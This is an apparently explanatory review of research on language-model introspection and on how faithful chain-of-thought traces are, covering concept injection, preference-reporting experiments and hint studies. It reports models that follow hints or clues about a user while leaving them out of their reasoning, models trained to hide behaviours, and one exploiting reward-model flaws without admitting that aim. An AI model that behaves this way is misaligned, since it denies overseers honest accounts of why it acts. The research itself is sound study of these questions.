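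The gains on preferences nobody installed may matter most, since developers usually want to know about these. However, these preferences were not set with random weights, so the model could guess them. It can use the same common sense to choose Jean Valjean's cereal and to say what he cares about. Some of the improvement may come from learning to express such judgements on a scale from −100 to 100.

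### Remembering a fact about Macbeth

Using random weights rules out guessing, but a model could still report a weight from memory. While learning to choose low ceilings for Macbeth, it might separately store the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ones. It could then report the right weight without drawing on whatever drives its choices. Morris and Plunkett call this "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They quote Betley and colleagues, who had already recognised that a model's behaviour and its self-description might be "two different effects of the same training data".

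Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their models were introspecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call the Plunkett result the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but see a real possibility that the models were reporting a stored fact.

This explanation is plausible because models can work out facts that none of their training examples state. In one task that Wang and colleagues studied, a model learns the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities and can then name the real city. In another, it learns the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and can then describe the function. Neither ability involves self-knowledge. Macbeth's weights are also a hidden pattern behind a set of examples, so a model that describes them may only be reporting what it has learned about Macbeth, not what it knows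 about itself.

Singh and colleagues add that an outsider could estimate the weights by asking the model to make enough choices, as the researchers did. The model therefore has an advantage only over someone who sees a single conversation. That advantage isn't privileged access by the stricter standard that Song, Lederman and colleagues defend.

### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose internal workings can be inspected. They again used 100 characters with five random weights each, kept choices and reports in separate conversations, and trained only on choices. They trained an "adapter", a small set of extra parameters that modifies what a model does, and left the original models unchanged.

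They then compared two checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. At the earlier one, the largest model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. At the later one, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Its choices had become slightly better and its reports far more accurate, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

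The earlier checkpoint is an unusually clear case of a mismatch between behaviour and stated reason, because the model consistently acted on preferences it couldn't describe and the researchers knew what those preferences were. Learning to act on a preference and becoming able to report it seem to be separate steps, at least for this model. The delay isn't universal. In Gemma-4, another family of models, either choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed inaccurate. The Qwen3 model's reports were also comparatively accurate throughout training if it could write out its reasoning before answering, but Atkinson and colleagues tried this on only one training run.

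Model size also mattered. Before the training, all but the smallest Qwen3 model reported their preferences better than chance, probably because common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. The training then gave them preferences that defied common sense. All of them learned to choose according to these new preferences, but in this comparison only the largest, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), began to regain its accuracy in reporting them.

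The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative accuracy, meaning they tended to report lower weights for the attributes they weighed more heavily. Random answers would have scored about zero, so these models did worse than chance. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation, which depends on where in the model the preference is.

### Where the preference sits

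A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more layers of the two checkpoints and found that the accurate checkpoint relied on layers about five or six places earlier than the other did. They suspected that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference appears in early enough layers for the model's existing language machinery to use it.

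They tested this on a 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately after training on all its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model's reports became markedly more accurate. To check whether training fewer layers helps wherever they are, they also trained only later layers. Accuracy was then around zero or negative.

The inaccurate models therefore resemble P.S., the split-brain patient, in one way. The snow scene could guide his left hand but not reach his speech, and a preference in the late layers can apparently guide a model's choice without being available to its report. Unlike in P.S.'s case, researchers could make the model's preference reportable by moving it to different layers.

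The negative scores may have a related cause. The 40-layer model also scored below zero when its late layers were open to training, so the smaller models may have stored their preferences only in late layers. This would explain why their reports were uninformative, but not why their scores were negative rather than near zero.

### Do choosing and reporting share machinery?

If an accurate report is grounded, the parts of the model that produce the choice should also help to produce the report. Atkinson and colleagues looked for this overlap in four steps:

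1. They froze the early and late checkpoints and briefly trained a small extra adapter on top of each, for one new character.
2. They repeated this for other characters and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one based on the late checkpoint reported accurately.
3. They turned each extra adapter up gradually from zero to full strength, and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the choices and to the reports.
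4. They compared the two resulting lists of numbers, *a* for choosing and *b* for reporting, by their cosine similarity.

The formula is:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose an adapter has three parts, which contribute 4, 1 and 0 to choosing and 3, 2 and 0 to reporting. The similarity is 14 / (√17 × √13), or about 0.94. If the contributions to choosing were 0, 1 and 4 instead, the similarity would be about 0.13.

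The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, the contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but those to choosing peaked at layer 49. The team also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Recovering the same share of the effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones.

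The worry was that the report might draw on a separate stored fact that the choice doesn't use. Shared machinery makes that less likely, though 0.34 is far enough below 1 that it remains possible. If the same stored fact about Macbeth guides both the choice and the report, that fact is the preference, and the report is grounded.

The comparison is also confounded, because all the accurate models were based on the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the early checkpoint. The difference in similarity could come from anything else that changed between the two. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint, and found that similarity was only weakly related to accuracy (correlation 0.197, 95% interval 0.006 to 0.375). Similarity scores in the main test also overlapped between accurate and inaccurate models, so we can't tell from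 the test whether a particular model's report is grounded.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) may provide better evidence against the idea that a model just reports a separate stored fact about itself. They trained a model to say whether its answer to a question would change if they removed a hint. They took the "correct" explanations from the model's behaviour before this training and never updated them, even though its behaviour then drifted. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have given the old explanation.

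When Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from one question to another, the effects on the model's answers and on its explanations correlated at 0.89. But the explanations matched the new behaviour only when the training also discouraged large changes in behaviour. Otherwise, they matched the model's old behaviour better than its current one, and the correlation was 0.53.

### Accounts that contradict each other

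Other fine-tuned models don't describe themselves consistently. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose questions on which neither ambiguity nor indifference would excuse contradictory answers. Another model then sorted the answers into incompatible positions.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary chat models answered very consistently, with the equivalent of about 1.06 equally common positions per question. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code had about 2.4. When asked whether it had goals that its developers hadn't intended, it answered once that it strove for "maximum power and influence" and another time that it wanted to "make the world a better place", even if that meant breaking rules. When asked how it differed from a standard assistant, it mentioned generating malware in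 one answer and a talent for love letters in another. Graham and colleagues picked these answers because they were striking, and most of the model's answers were more generic.

The model's two accounts of its goals can't both be right, but nobody can tell which is wrong, or whether both are, because training on insecure code doesn't install a particular goal that researchers could check the answers against, as they can with Macbeth's weights. The model's score on a maths test also fell by 16 percentage points, so some of the inconsistency may come from general damage to the model. When Graham and colleagues fine-tuned models on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in ordinary data restored the models' consistency.

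Betley and colleagues asked models like this one to rate the security of their code from 0 to 100. An average rating can be about right even when the individual answers contradict each other. The same caution applies to the studies of random weights, because Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports per character and Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24. A user who asks only once may get a less accurate report than these averages suggest.

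### Preferences that nobody installed

Models do much worse when researchers ask them about tendencies they already have. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The table shows how well different predictions matched what a model did.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
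|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |

This resembles the job application study, in which outside observers did as well as the participants. The models seem to apply a theory of how AI systems behave to themselves, with a bias in their own favour. They predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. More capable models were no better at identifying what was distinctive about them.

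The results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, because predicting how often one will give in to pressure is a different task from reporting a weight. But they make it risky to assume that a model that reports accurately about Macbeth's condos will also report accurately about its ordinary behaviour.

Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, found a similar contrast between installed and native preferences. They asked models to describe themselves and gave the descriptions to other models as instructions. On average, the descriptions didn't make the other models' choices more like those of the model described. When a model wrote its description while following an explicit policy, the description worked almost as well as the policy itself. But that model could read the policy, and a self-description can be accurate without being detailed enough for another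 model to imitate.

Training on reports can get a model to describe some behaviours it would otherwise deny. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of models with known behaviours and trained a single adapter to make each one describe its own. They then applied the adapter to 56 new models that other researchers had trained to conceal a behaviour, and 50 of them gave at least one correct description.

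The adapter was less successful with motives. One model had learned dozens of habits that all exploited flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. It admitted 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and two without it. It never said that it was trying to get a higher score, which was the aim connecting these habits.

A hidden aim of this kind is very different from Macbeth's preferences about condos, which consist of five numbers that add up in a fixed way. Real motives can depend on the situation, conflict with each other or matter only in rare cases, and nobody knows whether models would report those as accurately. The models also had no reason to hide Macbeth's preferences about ceilings. A model trained to seem helpful might have learned to keep quiet about a less acceptable preference, as Ruth might about her neighbour.

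## Whether a model's report depends on its internal state

A model that accurately reports Macbeth's taste in condos might only be repeating a fact it stored during training. Researchers can rule this out by changing the model's internal state just before they ask about it, since no stored fact could then contain the answer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a method called *concept injection*. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that experimenters can't set a specific internal representation in a person and then ask the person about it. Desmurget came close by stimulating surgical patients' brains, but surgeons don't know which current would produce the representation of a specific concept, such as "bread".

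### Adding a concept and asking about it

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Researchers can record these numbers and alter them. To inject the concept of bread, Lindsey would:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations just before it answers.
2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the activations for bread. The difference is a pattern that stands for bread.
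3. Start a new conversation, and tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials.
4. On an injection trial, multiply the pattern by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at one layer, while the model processes the question and answers it.
5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Suppose a layer had only three activations (real ones have thousands). If they were (4, 1, 7) for bread and (3, 1, 2) on average for other words, subtracting the second from the first would give the pattern (1, 0, 5). At strength 2, Lindsey would add (2, 0, 10) to the layer's activations. The conversation never mentions bread, so the model can't get the answer from the text.

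Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept. Otherwise, a model that had started writing about bread could have noticed this in its own text and inferred that the concept had been injected. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that was among the best Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

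The 20% figure is for injections at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and at the best strength. The model often failed to report weak injections, and very strong ones produced garbled text. In one trial with the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

The lack of false alarms seems to depend on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Models without this later training fairly often claimed to detect injections when there were none, and did no better overall than chance. Lindsey also checked whether injections simply make a model say yes, and found that they didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to do so on unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

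### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state. It must be accurate and grounded, in the senses already defined, and must also have:

- **Internality:** the state affects the description from inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers something about its state before it puts this into words.

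Concept injection tests grounding directly, because the researcher changes the model's internal state and sees whether its report changes. Metacognitive representation is the hardest criterion to test. Suppose a researcher makes a model more likely to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then finish with "love" because that word is now the most likely. The answer is true and grounded, but the model may not have registered anything about itself. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model detects an injected thought, since making it more likely to say "love" doesn't by itself make it more likely to say "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an argument that this is the best existing test against causal bypassing, for much the same reason. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for metacognitive representation is still indirect.

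### Could an outsider have given the same answer?

Song and colleagues also require privileged access, meaning that a report must be more reliable than anything a third party could work out with the same amount of computation or less. They applied this standard to models' reports of their own temperature setting. Four OpenAI and Google models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were. But none of the models did better than chance, so temperature was a poor example of introspection, and the comparison can't show whether models ever have an advantage over outsiders.

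An earlier experiment did find such an advantage. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and another to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. Lindsey describes an objection from Song and others that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself.

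Singh and colleagues add that a model could predict its answer by working it out internally and using the result as its prediction. This would give the model an advantage over outsiders, but it wouldn't require any insight into why the model behaves as it does. Similarly, Ruth could imagine next Saturday morning and correctly predict that she will vacuum at seven, without learning whether she will do it out of spite or for lack of time.

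Singh and colleagues make privileged access the first of two conditions for introspection, and found in May 2026 that some well-known experiments don't meet it. In one, Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then asked it to predict the labels of new sentences. Some labels came from a classifier trained to detect immoral behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. A model can predict those labels by judging the behaviour, without using information about its activations. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the moral categories before training the classifier, the model did little better than it would have by always picking the more common label.

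In another experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used labels based on how strongly a model "believed" a true fact or a false claim in its prompt. A simple classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the false claim itself, predicted these labels at least as well as the model did.

### An alarm for anything unusual

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the first condition, because the injection leaves no trace in the text. Their other condition, *second-order computation*, requires the report to come from a representation of the model's own state, much as higher-order thought theory requires a thought about an intention. They argue that Lindsey's test can't show whether a report meets this condition. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were larger than usual. This rule would pass the test without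 representing anything about the model's thoughts, because every altered state in the test was also unusual.

To separate the two, they added trials that were unusual but involved no injection. For example, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it said must relate to sushi. They tested five open models, whose activations anyone can alter, and four often mistook the prompt for an injection. The table gives results for three of the five when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection".

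| Model | Reported an injection when nothing was done | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported an injection when the prompt pushed a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma reported an injection far more often when the prompt pushed a concept than when an injection had occurred. This was somewhat reasonable, because "injection" was the closest available description of what the prompt had done. But when Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection.

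Llama-3.1-70B partly succeeded with one wording of the three-way question, answering "injection" on 40% of real injection trials and 17% of trials with a pushy prompt. The injections that the models detected best were also mostly in the first few layers, where changing the activations is more like changing the words. Lindsey's injections worked best much later in the model, where they might be easier to distinguish from a prompt. Singh and colleagues couldn't check this on Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it.

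Their second condition is also stricter than it needs to be for a report to be useful. A smoke alarm has no concept of smoke, but people are right to leave the building when it goes off. A model's report that worked like this would also be grounded, since the altered activations would cause it. A more practical worry is that such a report would give very little information about what has happened.

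Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report this problem in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models and counted only coherent replies. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections but named the right concept in only 14% of trials. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

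"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, as "cake" is to "bread".

Correct guesses also tended to come later in Qwen's answers than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected about as many injections but named the concept much less often. The right name therefore seems to come largely from the injection continuing to push Qwen towards the word as it answers. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then guess what it was.

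Even Qwen's reports of detecting an injection need careful interpretation, because at many layers it answered yes about as often when asked whether *another* model had received one. At one of the more promising settings, 29% of the time it reported feeling as though it had hands, and 16% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it has some ability to introspect.

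### Whether and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task with fewer loopholes and then looked for the parts of the model that perform it. They showed a model ten numbered words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the number of the affected word or answer "none". The table shows the results with the words numbered in order and for two controls.

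| Model | Injected concept located | "None" when nothing was injected | Random pattern of the same size located | Replaced word located, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 70% | 7% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 93% | 0% | 3% |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10% of the time. But the results depended heavily on the labels. When the team shuffled the numbers, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection.

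The team then studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. They ran the same prompt with and without an injection and copied the outputs of selected heads from one run into the other. In each model, they found 32 middle-layer "gate heads" that influence whether the model reports an injection. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine where it reports one.

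Copying the gate heads' outputs from a run without an injection made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the injection's location. In another test, the gate outputs came from an injection at one word and the router outputs from an injection at a different word. The models named the word from the router heads' injection on 38 to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' injection on 3 to 5%.

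This study answers several objections to earlier work. A general tendency to say yes can't explain how a model picks the correct position out of ten. The team scored only the first piece of text in each answer, so the model couldn't infer the injection from what it had already written. The models read the same text with and without an injection, and they mostly failed to locate a word that the team had replaced with another.

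The control with random patterns is weaker evidence than it seems against an alarm that responds only to the size of a change, because the comparison was unfair. Zou and colleagues searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located most accurately, but they didn't select the random patterns this way. The models might do badly on many ordinary concepts too. Lindsey's results are also evidence against such an alarm, since Opus 4.1 noticed random patterns on only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much greater strength.

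An alarm could also respond better to some concepts than to others without making those concepts available to report, just as a smoke alarm may be more sensitive to some fires. This would reconcile the results with those of Lederman and Mahowald.

Zou and colleagues included no trials in which a prompt pushed the model towards a concept, so they don't answer the main challenge from Singh and colleagues. They think anomaly detection can be the first stage of introspection rather than a rival to it, as long as the model processes the signal further before it answers. The gate heads are some evidence of such processing, but a simple anomaly detector could also have a gate.

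### Noticing a thought and knowing a reason

Another of Lindsey's experiments addresses intention more directly. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. It was more likely to say the word was intentional if Lindsey had injected the pattern for bread while it was processing the sentence.

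The injection had to match the word and come before it, which are Wegner and Wheatley's conditions of consistency and priority. Lindsey may therefore have produced a cleaner version of their I Spy experiment in a machine. The model's answer to "did I do this?" seems to depend partly on a check of what it was representing beforehand. This is a sensible method, but the injection can make it give the wrong answer.

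In Lindsey's examples, the model then made up a reason why bread had come to mind. It had no way to know the true reason, which was that a researcher had put it there. So a model can consult a real internal state to decide whether it meant to say something and still confabulate the reason, as P.S. did about the shovel.

A model can therefore notice an inserted concept without knowing why it acted. Guo and colleagues draw a related distinction between research on whether models can detect tampering and research on whether they can predict their own behaviour. A model could be good at detecting tampering and very bad at explaining itself. To give a true reason, it would have to identify the state that produced its choice, not just notice that some state was present. The shared machinery that Atkinson and colleagues found for choosing and reporting is more relevant to whether models can do this,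 because the preferences they studied did drive the choices.

An injected concept is also out of place in its context, and the model has usually been warned to look for it. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model's answers suggested awareness of the concept in just 2 of 50 injection trials. Real motives are rarely so unusual. If Ruth resents her neighbour most Saturdays, a mechanism that detects only unusual states would miss her resentment while she vacuumed.

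In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether models were aware of a cause that had changed their answers. The prompt for a multiple-choice question included a sentence claiming that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

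The explanations might still have drawn on the expert's opinion without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for signs of this and found several that seemed promising, but in the three models of the main analysis, none held up against a suitable control. In the most striking case, the model's explanation changed clearly when an internal pattern that tracked the expert's choice was altered. But altering a pattern built in the same way from scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with the expert. The fourth model had a positive result on one test, but the real and control changes differed in size, which makes the result hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes that it is "not established" whether the explanations use the real cause, so they still might.

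## Reasoning written before a model acts

Eftekharizadeh's models explained their answers only after giving them. Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a trace could have caused the choice.

Suppose Ruth writes in her diary on Friday night about whether to vacuum at seven the next morning. She concludes that she won't have time later, and on Saturday she vacuums at seven. She may have made up her mind by writing the entry, or she may have written it while coming to a decision she would have reached anyway. Or she may have already decided and written the entry to make her decision look reasonable. A model's reasoning trace could play any of these roles, and each would lead to different predictions.

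| Role of the trace | If someone cuts or alters the text | What the stated reasons are like |
|---|---|---|
| Drives the action | The action often changes to fit | They contribute to the choice, though other causes may too |
| Accompanies the action | The action stays the same | They are true only if they match what drives the choice |
| Justifies a choice already made | The action stays the same | They favour the choice, and lean towards reasons that sound good |

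Written reasoning can also be both a justification and a cause. This would be true of Ruth's page if spite made her look for a good reason to vacuum early, and she wouldn't have done it without finding one.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers first tested reasoning traces by adding a possible influence to the prompt and checking whether it appeared in the trace. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues used cues such as sample questions whose answers were always the same letter. The cues shifted the models' answers but didn't appear in their reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied this kind of test to models trained to reason at length. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated it with three small models. One of their hints was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint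 was missing from its trace at least 80% of the time, which they call consistent with the results of Chen's team and others.

Newer models vary widely in how often they mention hints they were given. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) put misleading hints into exam questions for 11 models in December 2025. GPT-5.2 mentioned the hint in 2% of trials, DeepSeek-R1 in 32% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. The overall rate was 20.7%. These figures include trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to disclose.

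When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the exam question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading it.

Mehta also told models to report any hints. It recorded reports in every trial with a hint, and in 68% of a separate set of trials without one. Neither figure is very informative, because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint". A reply of "there are no hints here" would apparently have counted.

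In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter measure to 15 openly available models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for opinions on matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them clues to the user's leanings. Each clue appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. A trace passed only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer to the user, so mentioning the clue wasn't enough.

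All 15 models stated this decision more often when the clue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also stated it more often for summaries than for raw material. Gema and colleagues then calculated how often a model followed a clue without saying so:

silent following = f × (1 − s)

Here *f* is the share of answers that follow the clue, and *s* is the share of those answers whose trace includes the decision to follow it. If half of all answers follow the clue and the decision appears in the trace for 60% of those, then 20% of all answers follow the clue silently. Every model followed clues silently more often when the clues came from tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

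Some of this may be coincidence. Each question had two sides, and across the models 43 to 58% of answers took the side the clue favoured. A model that ignored the clue might still match it about half the time, and in those cases there would be no tailoring to mention in the trace. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the clue, but they can't have removed it entirely. The rates also depend on which model grades the traces, since a second grader found more stated decisions for all 15 models.

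### Leaving out a cause and naming a false one

Suppose Ruth vacuums at seven partly because she is short of time and partly out of spite, and would stay in bed if either motive disappeared. If she mentions only the time, her explanation is true but incomplete. Her friend could act on it by offering to do some of Ruth's Saturday chores, and Ruth would sleep in. If spite were her only motive, the same explanation would be false, and she would still vacuum at seven despite the offer.

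A hint test can show that a trace left something out. To show that a trace named a false reason, researchers would have to take away the reason it did give and find that the answer stayed the same. (A trace can also turn an omission into a falsehood, for instance by saying that the model considered nothing but the chemistry.)

Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of what hint tests count as unfaithful is merely incomplete, partly because a model may mention the hint if it gets more attempts. With 16 traces per question, Gemma 3, a small Google model, had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its traces would reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and users usually see just one trace. Extra attempts also made little difference to the small models when the hint was in a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares.

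Their better argument comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. Without the hint, and with the trace it wrote in that condition, the model gives the professor's answer a probability of 10%.
2. The researchers add the hint but keep the old trace. The probability rises to 30%, so the hint has a direct effect of 20 points.
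3. They remove the hint and insert the trace that the model wrote when it had seen the hint, which never mentions the professor. The probability is now 35%, so the hint has an indirect effect of 25 points, through the trace.

With the professor hint, all three small models showed an indirect effect on all three sets of questions. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets. Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge was poor at spotting mentions of the hint, so some of the traces classified as not mentioning it may have done so.

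If the result holds, the trace affected the model's answer, but that isn't very reassuring. The professor's opinion seems to lead the model to write arguments for the professor's answer, and those arguments make the model more likely to give that answer. A reader would see arguments that contributed to the answer, but wouldn't learn why the model wrote those arguments and not others.

### When the answer settles

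Researchers can also test a trace by altering it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Replacing the trace with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from extra computation. Rewording the trace made little difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing.

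Difficulty matters for newer models too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a trace. They compared it with a second language model that read only the text so far. On questions that mostly required recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but their rates differed more for GPT-OSS 120B. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so these moments seem to reflect real uncertainty.

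Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, interrupted reasoning traces after every sentence and forced the model to answer. They kept only traces in which reasoning had made a clear difference, so their results don't cover traces in which it made none. Even so, Gemma 4 often reached its final answer within the first 13 to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, within the first 43 to 68%. The models often kept questioning and rechecking an answer that no longer changed.

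Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the answer had settled, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after that point. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in the second case the model could still read the unaltered first part. When they changed half of the later numbers, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs, so the later text still had some effect on the answer.

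### A key, a door and a borrowed trace

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on a task where it had to act as well as answer. The model moved through a small grid, where it had to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote a reasoning trace and moved left, right, up or down. Across 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted each trace at up to 80 points and forced the model to choose a move.

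The preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the trace (a median of 49%). The text also announced a choice in 753 decisions, and in all but one of them the preference had settled before the announcement. The median lead was 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

The model's preference changed six times on average before it settled, which suggests that something was still undecided and the model was not just pretending to deliberate. The announcement was also bound to come late, because it counted only if the text concluded in favour of the final move and mentioned no other move afterwards. Only 37% of preferences had settled by the time the text first mentioned any candidate move.

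The text the model wrote after settling on a move is harder to interpret. Sentences describing the grid fell from 68% of the text to 29%, while sentences in which the model worked on the problem rose from 25% to 45%. The model may have been justifying its move or checking it.

If a model settles on its answer early, that doesn't prove its stated reasons are false. Lanham and colleagues noted in 2023 that reasoning produced after a conclusion can still be faithful. If Ruth makes a decision at six o'clock because she is short of time, and writes down that reason at half past, the reason she gives is true. Libet's participants, too, may have noticed their intentions late without being wrong about them. Nor can we assume the reasons are complete when the model settles late, since a hint can influence the answer by shaping the written reasoning without being mentioned in it.

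To test whether the text affected the move, Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with part of a trace from another decision that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60 to 67% to the move from the borrowed trace, and only 13 to 17% to the move it had originally made on that grid. The first tenth of a borrowed trace was enough to have this effect.

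The text therefore affects the model's behaviour, at least in this task, but perhaps not by giving the model a reason to act. Early text mostly describes the grid, so a borrowed trace may just have given the model wrong information about where it was.

A second test avoided this problem by adding a sentence to the model's own trace stating that its second-favourite move was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, the added sentence changed its preference every time. At 95% or above, it still did so 62.5% of the time, whereas a neutral sentence changed the preference in about 10% of all cases. Even a strong preference can therefore change, and it may usually persist partly because the model goes on to write text that agrees with it.

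The "belief-action gap" of the title is a separate measure of how much value the model loses by not making the best move according to its estimated beliefs and values. Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's belief about its position from its internal activity, and the value it placed on each position from its past moves. In their example, moving up is worth 3.95 and moving right 2.47, so a model that moves right has a gap of 1.48. The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, which suggests that reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its apparent preferences. However, this is weak evidence, because the estimated values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing.

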